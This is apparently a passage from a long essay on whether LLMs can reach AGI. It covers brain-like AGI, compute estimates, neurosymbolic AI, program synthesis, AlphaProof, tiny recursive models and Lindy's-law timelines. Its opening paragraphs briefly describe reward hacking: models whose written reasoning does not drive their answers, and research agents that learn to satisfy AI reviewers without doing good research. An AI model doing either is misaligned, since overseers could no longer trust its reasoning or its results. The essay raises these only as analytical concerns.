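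Rewarding the final result also leaves the reasoning behind it unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two possible problems. A model might write clear reasoning that had no effect on its answer, or rely on reasoning too vague for anyone to follow. These problems matter more in research, where people often have to judge a conclusion by the argument for it, than in mathematics, where a program can check the finished proof.

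The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested show how hard it is to find a good reward for such work. Acceptance by AI reviewers would be quick to measure, but an agent could learn to satisfy the reviewers without learning to do good research. Expert reviewers are better judges but too slow and expensive to mark millions of attempts. The most reliable sign of a good paper may be that other scientists successfully build on it, but by then the developers will probably have replaced the agent several times.

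## Could a brain-like learning algorithm be the successor?

People can learn contract law without first reading trillions of words, so some learning algorithm makes this possible. Steven Byrnes thinks this algorithm runs in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He expects superintelligence to come from researchers who work out the algorithm's principles and write a program that learns the same way. He calls such a program brain-like AGI. It wouldn't copy a particular person's brain or simulate individual neurons.

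### The argument from the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes reasons roughly as follows:

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. It starts out random and learns everything from vision to language.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small.
3. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had an obvious connection to life on the African savannah.
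4. A compact and very general learning algorithm therefore exists. Nobody has discovered it, and LLM developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

Anatomy reasonably supports the claim that the cortex is uniform. Antikythera's *Ourselves* says that sensory and motor areas are surprisingly similar in structure and wiring. In people blind from birth, areas that normally handle sight respond to Braille. *The Cerebral Cortex* infers that the same basic computation probably underlies areas that are harder to interpret, such as those for decisions, and names prediction as the leading candidate. But similar wiring doesn't guarantee similar computation, and nobody knows what the units do. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of conflicting theories.

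The genome argument is sound but weaker than it looks. The human genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, or one bit for roughly every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections. Learning therefore has to set nearly all of those connections. But 750 megabytes could hold a very complicated design, and even a short design can be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet that core took many years of research to reach. He also thinks the brain is much more complex than an LLM.

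One reader objected that farming had roots in older habits, since hunter-gatherers burned land to attract game and helped the plants they ate to grow. Rockets are a better example, but engineers rely on centuries of other people's discoveries to build them, so rockets are evidence about brains plus a culture that stores what people learn.

Byrnes illustrates his contrast with LLMs using the example of running a restaurant. He expects that developers would prepare an LLM for this by collecting emails and files from successful owners or by building a simulated restaurant for practice, whereas a human owner works things out on the job without either. Greenblatt replies that this difference hardly matters if an AI can prepare its own training quickly and cheaply, and he suspects that people would benefit from such preparation too. Byrnes answers that preparing the training is often slow or expensive,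 and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

### Learning and steering

A learning algorithm also needs something to aim for. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely build in advance. The steering part supplies rewards, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste or the pain of a burn.

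The steering part of a toddler's brain can detect sugar on the tongue but has no concept of a biscuit tin. The learning part discovers that opening the tin leads to sugar, starts to value the tin, and makes plans to reach it. In the same way, a game-playing program comes to value a position that leads to a win. Years later the toddler may want money to buy biscuits, although no gene specifies money as a goal.

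Beren Millidge's *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) describes the brain in similar terms, as 10 to 15 large specialised networks that learn from scratch, surrounded by a thin but influential layer of built-in machinery. Among other things, this layer adjusts rewards to the state of the body, so that food is more rewarding to someone who is hungry. Byrnes says in *My computational framework for the brain* that he is painting a picture and not really trying to justify it, and he later added corrections and retractions.

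Byrnes thinks learning from rewards and predictions is very different from imitation. If Alice hears Bob say something baffling, she will probably ask what he means, whereas pretraining teaches an LLM to produce Bob's words in the same context. Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar. A reader countered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel where artificial agents in a shared environment began to use signals with interpretable meanings. But those agents weren't imitating human text, so the experiment supports Byrnes's complaint about imitation while suggesting that ordinary neural networks don't have to learn by imitation.

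Greenblatt thinks developers could add a lot of imitation to a brain-like system and get useful results sooner. Byrnes expects the imitation to hinder the system, much as a reflex to repeat whatever someone else says would hinder a person. Greenblatt replies that LLMs gain general skills from the text they imitate, and that people learn by imitation too.

Another reader, who has modelled some of the structures beneath the cortex, disagrees with Byrnes about what LLMs are missing. This reader thinks the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job of building a predictive model, and that LLMs lack the machinery around that model. AGI might then be an LLM with additions. Byrnes answers that developers already know about the main tricks of the brain's other parts, including temporal-difference learning, and use them wherever they help.

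### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AGI from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card, whereas LLM developers use data centres. He doesn't defend the guess in *Foom & Doom 1* but refers readers to his *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). That essay is mostly about running a finished system. In it, he gives a 75% chance that a 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

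He starts from the number of signals that pass between neurons:

100 trillion connections × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second

If each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³, close to that maximum.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because running an algorithm directly takes far less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take much longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The principle is right, but he acknowledges that he doesn't justify the figure of 100.

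That figure matters a lot for training. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²² in 20 years, which would take the card 24 years at full speed. Dividing by 100 reduces this to about three months. Byrnes thinks training on a single card might take many months, so he must be counting on reductions of this kind, or on learning that is much more efficient than a human childhood. In practice he expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre cards.

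Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, far less than its number of connections would suggest. After a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, he preferred a limit of 100 gigabytes. A mind near that limit wouldn't fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes stands by his odds.

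Others think much more hardware would be needed. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports, thinks training would take around 1,000 cards because of the memory required. One engineer allowed a byte for each of 68 trillion connections and calculated that this would take 960 data-centre cards, costing about $24 million. Critics also point out that graphics cards reach their advertised speeds on dense blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse. In 2022 Millidge estimated that training a network equivalent to the brain would cost $100 million to $1 billion. These estimates vary too much to show that a hobbyist could build an AGI, but a large AI company could afford the hardware or training at any of these prices.

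### Would someone have found it already?

A much better algorithm would be worth a fortune, so it is fair to ask why nobody has found one. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is high. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, which might have an elegant proof even though it has been so hard to find.

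Suitcases are a poor comparison because few people were trying to improve them, whereas researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain. Their failure to find the brain's learning algorithm makes it less likely that the answer is simple and close, though it doesn't show that the algorithm is beyond reach.

Greenblatt offers a better explanation for the delay: experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become cheap. By his rough estimate, the computing power for one such training run cost about $200,000 in 2025. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's guess that one gaming card is enough. If he is right, well-equipped laboratories have had sufficient hardware for about a decade, which makes it harder to blame a lack of computing power for the absence of brain-like AGI. Byrnes's argument therefore requires the missing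 idea to be hard to find, even if it is simple.

### Do transformers already do what the cortex does?

One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* quotes Millidge's claim that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, developers may already have the general algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing.

Millidge's 2022 essay supports this by comparing sizes. He estimated that the brain's language areas have 400 to 700 billion connections. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion weights, and he judged such models to be roughly at human level in language. He concluded that a connection does about as much as a weight. But by the same method, the brain's hearing areas have 700 billion to a trillion connections, while OpenAI's Whisper used only 1.2 billion weights to transcribe speech nearly as well as people do.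 Either the brain does much more with sound than transcribe it, as Millidge allows, or the match in language was partly a coincidence.

Brain research offers some support too. Researchers at the University of Oxford built a model in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning, where the right answers come from the data themselves, as when an LLM learns to predict the next token. The model is a proposal, and its predictions still need testing. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf describes comparing activity in AI models with activity in the brain, as one might compare two people's brains. A good match would suggest that both represent language in similar ways, but they could have learned to do so by quite different methods.

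Language models need to read far more than people do, which suggests that the two learn by different methods. Millidge calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop for 80 years would read about 10 billion tokens. LeCun counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text, at least 2,000 times as much. Millidge thinks brains probably learn more from less data, partly because people can seek out the experiences they need, and he doubts that current AI designs make the best use of data. He expects that matching the brain will probably take more data-efficient designs or training methods, but he sees no fundamental barrier.

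Several newer designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, process text differently from transformers and match them without clearly beating them. The critic who quoted Millidge takes this as a sign that design matters little and most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the limit might lie in the approach these designs share. That explanation is at least as plausible, because all of these models learn to predict text through small adjustments to their weights, so comparing them can't show how well a different way of learning would work. Byrnes points out that design can matter even within this approach, because LSTMs, an older kind of network, improved along a different curve from transformers as researchers gave them more computing power.

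The cortex proves that a better learner is possible, but such a learner might not have to resemble it. The Transmitter notes that today's networks use greatly simplified neurons and learn very differently from children, yet produce humanlike output. Many scientists take this as a sign that the biological details don't matter.

### One idea or twenty?

Evolution works by small changes, and mostly keeps the ones that help. One of Byrnes's critics infers from this that the brain's algorithm is unlikely to be a single trick. It might combine 20 separate innovations, each useful by itself and hard to discover. Researchers who found a few of them might get an AGI that was very expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled person. They would still have a lot of work to do.

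Another reader replied that engineers may not be able to follow evolution's path. Modern steam engines developed gradually from cruder ones that worked, but a copy of a modern engine built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. The reader also suggested that the rat brain might already contain all the important design ideas, and that evolution then mostly had to make the brain bigger.

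Millidge's figures fit that suggestion. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as one would expect of a primate brain its size. This is good evidence that human and monkey brains share much of their design, which supports Byrnes's view. It also suggests that size accounts for much of the difference between them, which is closer to what LLM developers have been betting on.

### What brain-derived AI has achieved

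LLMs are artificial neural networks, which Quanta Magazine (2025) traces back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron in the brain as a device that is either on or off. Some researchers think AI has since moved too far from how the brain works. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta and two Microsoft researchers compare LLMs with the brain, which learns continuously and spreads its work across many parts.

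Numenta's co-founder Jeff Hawkins has a theory of how those parts work together. He proposes that each small column of cortex learns its own models of whole objects by combining sensory input with information about how the sensor is moving. The columns then vote on which object they are sensing. One finger on the rim of a mug doesn't provide enough information to distinguish it from a bowl, but a second finger on the handle can.

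The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has turned this theory into a program called Monty and made the code public. In 2025 its developers published tests on a standard set of 77 household objects, in which Monty moved a simulated sensor over an object to identify it and its orientation. They reported that Monty learned quickly with little computing power, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. Critics say LLMs lack this kind of continual learning, but recognising household objects is a far simpler task than running a company.

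Byrnes wouldn't be surprised by such modest results, because he expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. That is possible, but it means that the failures and small successes of today's brain-derived systems provide little evidence for or against his theory.

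## When does a changed language model count as a different lineage?

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that AGI might be an LLM with additions. If so, people could agree on exactly how the system works and still disagree about whether an LLM had reached AGI, because there is no accepted rule for how many additions turn an LLM into something else.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses a family tree to ask which common ancestor AGI and today's LLMs will share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to get the brain's learning algorithms onto computers. As he reads them, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be an LLM, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

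The branches of this tree mark different kinds of change, though. Multi-layer networks (1967) and transformers (2017) were new network designs. Chatbots (2022) came from a new way of training, and reasoning models (2024) came partly from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. We can't tell from the tree where to put a system that keeps the transformer and changes everything else.

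### Four tests of kinship

A language model can change in its architecture, its training objective, the source of its data, or whether it learns in use, and it helps to examine each change separately. The architecture limits how much a system can calculate before each output. The objective determines which outputs training makes more likely, such as human-sounding text or correct proofs. A system that learns from its own experience may not pick up the human concepts it would learn from human writing. If a system's weights keep changing in use, tests done before its release are a poorer guide to its behaviour a year later.

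| System | Architecture | Training objective | Source of data | Learns in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot of 2023 | Transformer | Predict the next token, then please human raters | Human text and ratings | No |
| RL-trained reasoning agent | Transformer | Predict the next token, then get checkable tasks right | Human text and its own attempts | Only through notes |
| Text diffusion model | Usually a transformer | Fill in hidden tokens | Human text | No |
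| State-space model | Running summary instead of attention | Predict the next token | Human text | No |
| Robot controller built on a vision-language model | Transformer | Predict text about images, then copy demonstrated movements | Text, images and robot recordings | No |
| AlphaProof | Transformer, tree search and proof checker | Predict the next token, copy human proof steps, then find proofs | Code, mathematics and its own attempts | Yes, on one hard problem at a time |
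| JEPA planner | Usually a transformer, plus a planner | Predict summaries of video | Video and robot recordings | No |
| Brain-like system (hypothetical) | Unknown | Predict its senses and earn built-in rewards | Its own experience | Yes |

Architecture alone is a poor test. A state-space model such as Mamba updates a fixed-size summary after every token, whereas a transformer, the usual architecture for LLMs, uses attention to draw on all the earlier text. If architecture determined lineage, a Mamba chatbot that reached AGI would prove LeCun right about LLMs, even though it had learned from the same text in the same way as a transformer. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped build as an alternative to LLMs, would count as their close relative because it uses transformers.

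A text diffusion model starts with an answer in which every token is hidden and fills them in over several passes, in any order. Like an ordinary LLM, it is trained to give the true tokens a high probability, so it learns much the same thing. The change can still be useful. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team called the ARChitects improved substantially on its own left-to-right system by switching to a diffusion model adapted to grids. The team came second in the 2025 contest, with 16.5% on ARC-AGI-2. LeCun's argument about errors piling up applies less clearly to a diffusion model that can revise tokens it has already filled in.

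A model's source of data can change gradually, as the reasoning agent's does. It first learns from human text, and the longer its developers continue RL, the more it learns from its own attempts. There is no obvious point at which it stops being an imitator of people and becomes a learner from experience.

Hybrids are harder to classify because they descend from two lineages, and a classification by lineage normally allows only one. Marcus anticipated this problem in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). He wrote that if the first AGI were half LLM and half symbolic system, champions of LLMs might declare victory, and he would be entitled to declare a moral victory too.

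### Marcus and the software around the model

In symbolic AI, an early leading approach in the field, a computer applies explicit rules such as if–then statements. The Cyc project has been collecting such rules since 1984 and now holds more than 25 million, such as "a daughter is a child". Neurosymbolic AI combines symbolic systems with neural networks. Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while symbolic systems are good at generalising but weak at learning.

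He bases this partly on experiments he published in 1998 and describes in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. They correctly copied most new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers with the other ending. A one-line program that returns its input, *x*, works for every number because the variable *x* can stand for anything.

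Combining neural networks with symbolic programs can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes work by Jiayuan Mao, who used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, the hybrid reaches 92%.

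Marcus now thinks the industry has quietly adopted his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line file in the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The file is largely one if–then statement with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM" and calls this a "massive vindication". He counts AlphaProof as neurosymbolic too, along with any LLM that runs code.

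Marcus set this standard in advance, writing in 2022 that the field would have changed paradigm if it used LLMs as only one component of a larger architecture, with features such as a memory for symbolic statements. He put the probability that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and the probability that it needed symbols at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%.

But the standard excludes almost nothing, because nearly all software contains if–then statements, including the web browser people use for ChatGPT. The Hacker News commenter anuramat objected that a tool isn't part of the machine that learns, and that using Python doesn't make a person symbolic. It seems more useful to ask what the rules do. In Mao's system, the rules work out the answer, whereas much of an agent's harness only connects the model to its tools.

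Marcus also told the World Science Festival that most recent progress has come from outside the LLM. Some evidence supports this. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model, though the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. On ARC-AGI-3, however, scores on a standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months as companies released better models. The harness and the model both matter, and these results don't show that most recent progress came from outside the LLM.

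In 2025 Marcus gave models like o3 only a remote chance of reaching AGI, yet he also credited o3 with vindicating neurosymbolic AI. If o3 counts as neurosymbolic when it succeeds by running code, its failures with the same tools also count against neurosymbolic AI. He could answer that he never claimed a neurosymbolic hybrid was sufficient. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the approach "just a starting point" and admits that one efficient hybrid he praises works only on the kind of task its designers built it for.

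### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wants AI to rely much more on symbolic methods. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to merge deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples.

Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the computer has 20 basic operations, such as "rotate", "mirror" and "recolour the largest shape". It tries sequences of operations until one turns the first grid of every pair exactly into the second, then runs that program on a new grid. Three examples may be enough, whereas a neural network usually needs many more. The drawback is the number of possible programs:

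5 operations: 20⁵ = 3.2 million programs

10 operations: 20¹⁰ = about 10 trillion programs

A neural network can help by predicting which operations look promising. If it narrows the choice to three at each step, only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, ten-step programs remain. The search fails if the network discards an operation the solution needs, or if the basic operations can't express the rule. Several programs may also fit the examples but produce different outputs for the new grid, so the system needs a way to choose between them, such as preferring the shortest.

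Ndea says most leading AI laboratories regard program synthesis as a small part of AGI, while its own founders consider it as important as deep learning. In April 2026 the company posted a quotation about a more radical aim, building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", called Symbolic Descent. In Alexander's tree, such a system would branch off before 2010, much earlier than LeCun's proposed successor. Ndea has not yet shown that Symbolic Descent works.

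Whether LLMs have already refuted Chollet depends on what counts as program search. Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) that deep learning was not enough to win their contest. Less than two years later, LLMs had nearly perfect scores on the original test. But Chollet and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning can be read as a program in natural language. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version that thinks for longer used 138,000. Much of that longer reasoning might be trying out and checking candidate solutions. If that is program search, Chollet was right that the tests required it, but LLMs learned to do it without a separate symbolic system.

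Other hybrids let an LLM write the programs. In the 2025 contest, Jeremy Berman's system generated many candidate rules in plain English, tested them on the examples and refined the best. Julien Pourcel and colleagues trained an LLM on the record of its own searches, which improved its results by up to 52%. The LLM and the search depend on each other in these systems, so it is as reasonable to call them LLMs as to call them program synthesis.

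### Who does what in AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof divides the work among a neural network, a search procedure and Lean, the proof-checking program. Lean keeps track of what remains to be proved. The network takes this as input and suggests tactics, short commands that advance the proof. One example defines *p* as the smallest factor of *n*! + 1, a step in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean carries out or rejects each tactic, and the search procedure selects which of the resulting positions to explore further.

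The network also estimates how many steps remain. AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic, so training favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts, its value depends only on the longest part, so if one part needs three more steps and another needs eight, the value is −8, not −11. The designers presumably wanted the search to concentrate on the hardest part, since the proof is no use until every part is complete.

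This resembles AlphaZero, but the prover also owes something to language models. Its network is a transformer with 3 billion weights, which DeepMind first trained to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to copy about 300,000 proof steps written by people. A second model, based on Google's Gemini LLM, translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones for AlphaProof to practise on. Many translations changed the original problem, but that did no harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

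For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. With this extra training, it solved a further 15% of the problems in two difficult test sets, compared with a long search alone, but used far more computing power. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, though it needed days of computation rather than the hours contestants are given.

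Marcus cites AlphaProof as an example of neurosymbolic AI, and Silver and Sutton cite it as an example of learning from experience. A defender of LLMs can point out that a language model supplied AlphaProof's starting knowledge and practice problems. Each is right about part of the system. Marcus has a better case here than with Claude Code, because Lean checks every step of the reasoning against formal rules, and without those checks AlphaProof would have no reliable reward.

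Sutton told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element" to AI is probably a mistake. Lean is crafted by hand, but it contains no advice on how to find a proof, so AlphaProof had to learn that. Sutton's objection therefore applies much more strongly to Cyc, whose builders tried to write down common sense.

### A tiny network that keeps revising its answer

In October 2025, a researcher at Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which beat DeepSeek's R1 on Chollet's puzzles with about 96,000 times fewer weights (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*).

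| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM keeps a draft answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, both in the form of numbers. Given a puzzle *x*, a network *f* with only two layers repeats two updates:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times

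*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

TRM runs this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds, so a puzzle can pass through the same two layers 336 times. An LLM can do more computation on a problem by writing more text, whereas TRM revises the whole grid without writing any.

TRM's layers are transformer layers, so its architecture is related to GPT-4's. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes a version with partly different layers. TRM's training objective and data have little in common with an LLM's, because it was trained to produce correct grids from puzzles and altered copies of them, without any text.

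In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of TRM that scored 40% by solving 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. A single attempt scored 29%. Most of the model's repeated steps made little difference, since accuracy was already 38% after the first. TRM also gives every puzzle its own learned label. Replacing these labels with blank or random ones reduced accuracy to zero, so it is unclear how the model could handle a new puzzle without further training.

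Repetition helps more on other tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a simplified version of TRM that solved 85% of very hard Sudokus after 8 rounds and 97% after 64. On the ARC tests it scored 50.0% and 8.3%, modestly better than the original a year earlier but far behind the best LLMs. TRM is good evidence that some reasoning puzzles don't require a huge model, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program, and nobody has shown that its method extends to such tasks.

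### The case for calling them all LLMs

It is reasonable to see most of these hybrids as ordinary extensions of LLMs. Since the first chatbots, developers have added instruction tuning, image input, RL and tools, and the public has kept calling the result an LLM. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build general versions of harnesses like Poetiq's into their commercial models, so customers might not know the harness is there.

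One way to judge a hybrid is to imagine removing each part. Claude Code can't write code without its LLM, but the LLM is still a capable chatbot without Claude Code, so the LLM is clearly the main component. AlphaProof fails if it loses either its network or Lean, so those two parts are closer to equally important. TRM has no LLM to remove and isn't an extension of one in any useful sense.

If everything built around a pretrained text model counts as an LLM, then the claim by defenders of LLMs that "LLMs can reach AGI" is also weaker than it sounds, because it could be true even if AGI requires any number of new ideas.

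### What each prediction rules out

On the narrowest definition, an LLM is a network trained only to predict text and improved only by making it bigger. Such a system probably won't reach AGI, but that rules out very little, because no leading company relies on this method alone. On a broad definition, an LLM is any system whose core is a network pretrained on human text, even if it also uses RL, tools and search. The claim that LLMs won't reach AGI then rules out nearly everything the leading companies are building, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

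Scientific American reports that the vast majority of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level AI. The word "alone" matters, because an LLM that runs code is more than a neural network. Someone could agree with that majority and still expect a descendant of Claude to reach human-level AI.

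Suppose that the first AGI has a pretrained transformer at its core, has practised for years by RL, and writes and runs its own programs, but that its weights don't change in use. The main sceptics would be in very different positions:

| | What "LLM" covers | Would this AGI refute the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | A neural network without symbolic machinery | No, he could call it neurosymbolic |
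| Chollet | A model that lacks a separate way to search for programs | Arguable, since it writes and tests programs |
| Sutton and Silver | A system that learns mainly from human data | Arguable, since it also learned from years of practice |
| LeCun | A system that learns by predicting tokens, even if it also takes in images | Yes, if it could also deal with the physical world |
| Byrnes | A pretrained transformer with fixed weights, including one with RL, images and notes | Yes |

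Byrnes therefore makes the boldest prediction and Marcus the safest. Alexander makes none, since he leaves open whether LLMs will be enough. When someone says that "even the experts" doubt LLMs, it matters which of these predictions the experts have in mind, because Marcus could be right even if an improved version of Claude Code became an AGI.

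## How soon could a different lineage arrive, and could language models help build it?

Even if LLMs can't become AGI, AGI could be close if a new kind of AI arrives soon. People who think LLMs can't become AGI often conclude that it must be far off, but in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that the next kind of AI could come soon. He estimates the wait from how long the current kind has been around.

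### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. Suppose a technology has lasted *s* years and will last *T* more. The share of its life that is already over is *s* / (*s* + *T*). If we happen to be looking at a random moment in its life, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The technology will last more than *t* further years only if the share is below *s* / (*s* + *t*), so

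P(more than *t* years left) = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

The transformer came out in 2017, nine years ago. Setting *t* to 9 gives 9/18, an even chance that an equally important advance arrives within nine years. Setting *t* to 3 gives 9/12, so the chance that it arrives within three years is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago, which gives an even chance of a comparable advance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within a little over five.

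| Chance of an equally big advance within | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |
| 100 years | 92% | 86% |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance on this scale should put the chance of getting it within three to five years at 25%. He points out that people who think LLMs alone will reach AGI expect it at about the same time.

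The rule uses no information about AI, and would produce the same estimate for a nine-year-old restaurant. It is a fair reply to someone who insists, without giving a reason, that a new paradigm is decades away, but any evidence about the research should outweigh it. 2026 is also not a random moment in the life of the transformer, since people are asking what will replace it largely because it has been so successful.

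The answer also depends heavily on which milestone is used. The rule gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as written reasoning, which dates from 2024, will arrive within eight months. For an advance as big as multi-layer networks, which date from 1967, the chance reaches 25% after about 20 years. Someone who applied the rule to multi-layer networks in 1976 would have expected the next big step in about nine years, but in Alexander's family tree of AI it took 34, leaving a gap of 43 years between the two advances. This doesn't refute the rule, which would have allowed a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 years.

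A bigger problem is that the calculation estimates the wait for an important discovery, which may not be the one required for AGI. A new approach could change robotics as much as the transformer changed chatbots and still fall short of AGI. If the next big advance has only an even chance of being the right one, the 25% chance within three years drops to about 12%.

### From invention to use

Alexander considers two reasons why the wait might be longer than his Lindy estimate. The first is that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which roughly cancels this effect, and that AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate. He therefore regards the estimate as an upper bound. That is too strong, because more researchers shorten the wait only if some work on alternatives to LLMs.

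The second reason is that the lag between an invention and its full use could be shorter next time. Alexander thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they wouldn't need to do again. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. This is plausible for a design that runs well on the chips laboratories already have, but less so for one that needs different hardware or has to learn from robots acting in real time.

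He also expects laboratories to neglect new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he predicts "a few months of confusion" in which they try existing proposals before growth resumes. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that companies in a race are already working hard on every available avenue. The start-ups that LeCun and Silver founded have raised more than $2 billion between them, so investors, at least, are already funding alternatives. This work makes an early discovery more likely, but Alexander's "few months" looks optimistic because capable people have been trying some of those proposals for years.

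### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

Based on the research itself, Byrnes guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he stressed that nobody knows. He wouldn't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from a world without LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. The people who built GPT-4 also had to wait for huge data centres and many trained engineers, both of which now exist. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, judging by how far current researchers have got, and he accepts that it could take more than 25. Even if it does, he argues, people should start preparing now, since they routinely plan 25 years ahead for infrastructure and retirement.

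Cheap computing power is the best argument for the earlier dates. Greenblatt expects the price of a human lifetime's worth of computation to fall from his 2025 estimate of $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years. A university group could then afford dozens of attempts at an experiment that no company could have run in 2000. But Greenblatt thinks such reasons alone can't justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Alexander's rule gives a 38% to 53% chance of the advance alone over the same period.

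One of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite lesson from history. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's learning algorithm, so if LLMs stall, this reader sees no reason to expect something much better within a decade and would feel "a big sigh of relief". Lindy's law gives this view some support. If we date the search from 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts described neurons as switches, it has lasted 83 years, and the chance of success reaches 25% about 28 years from now.

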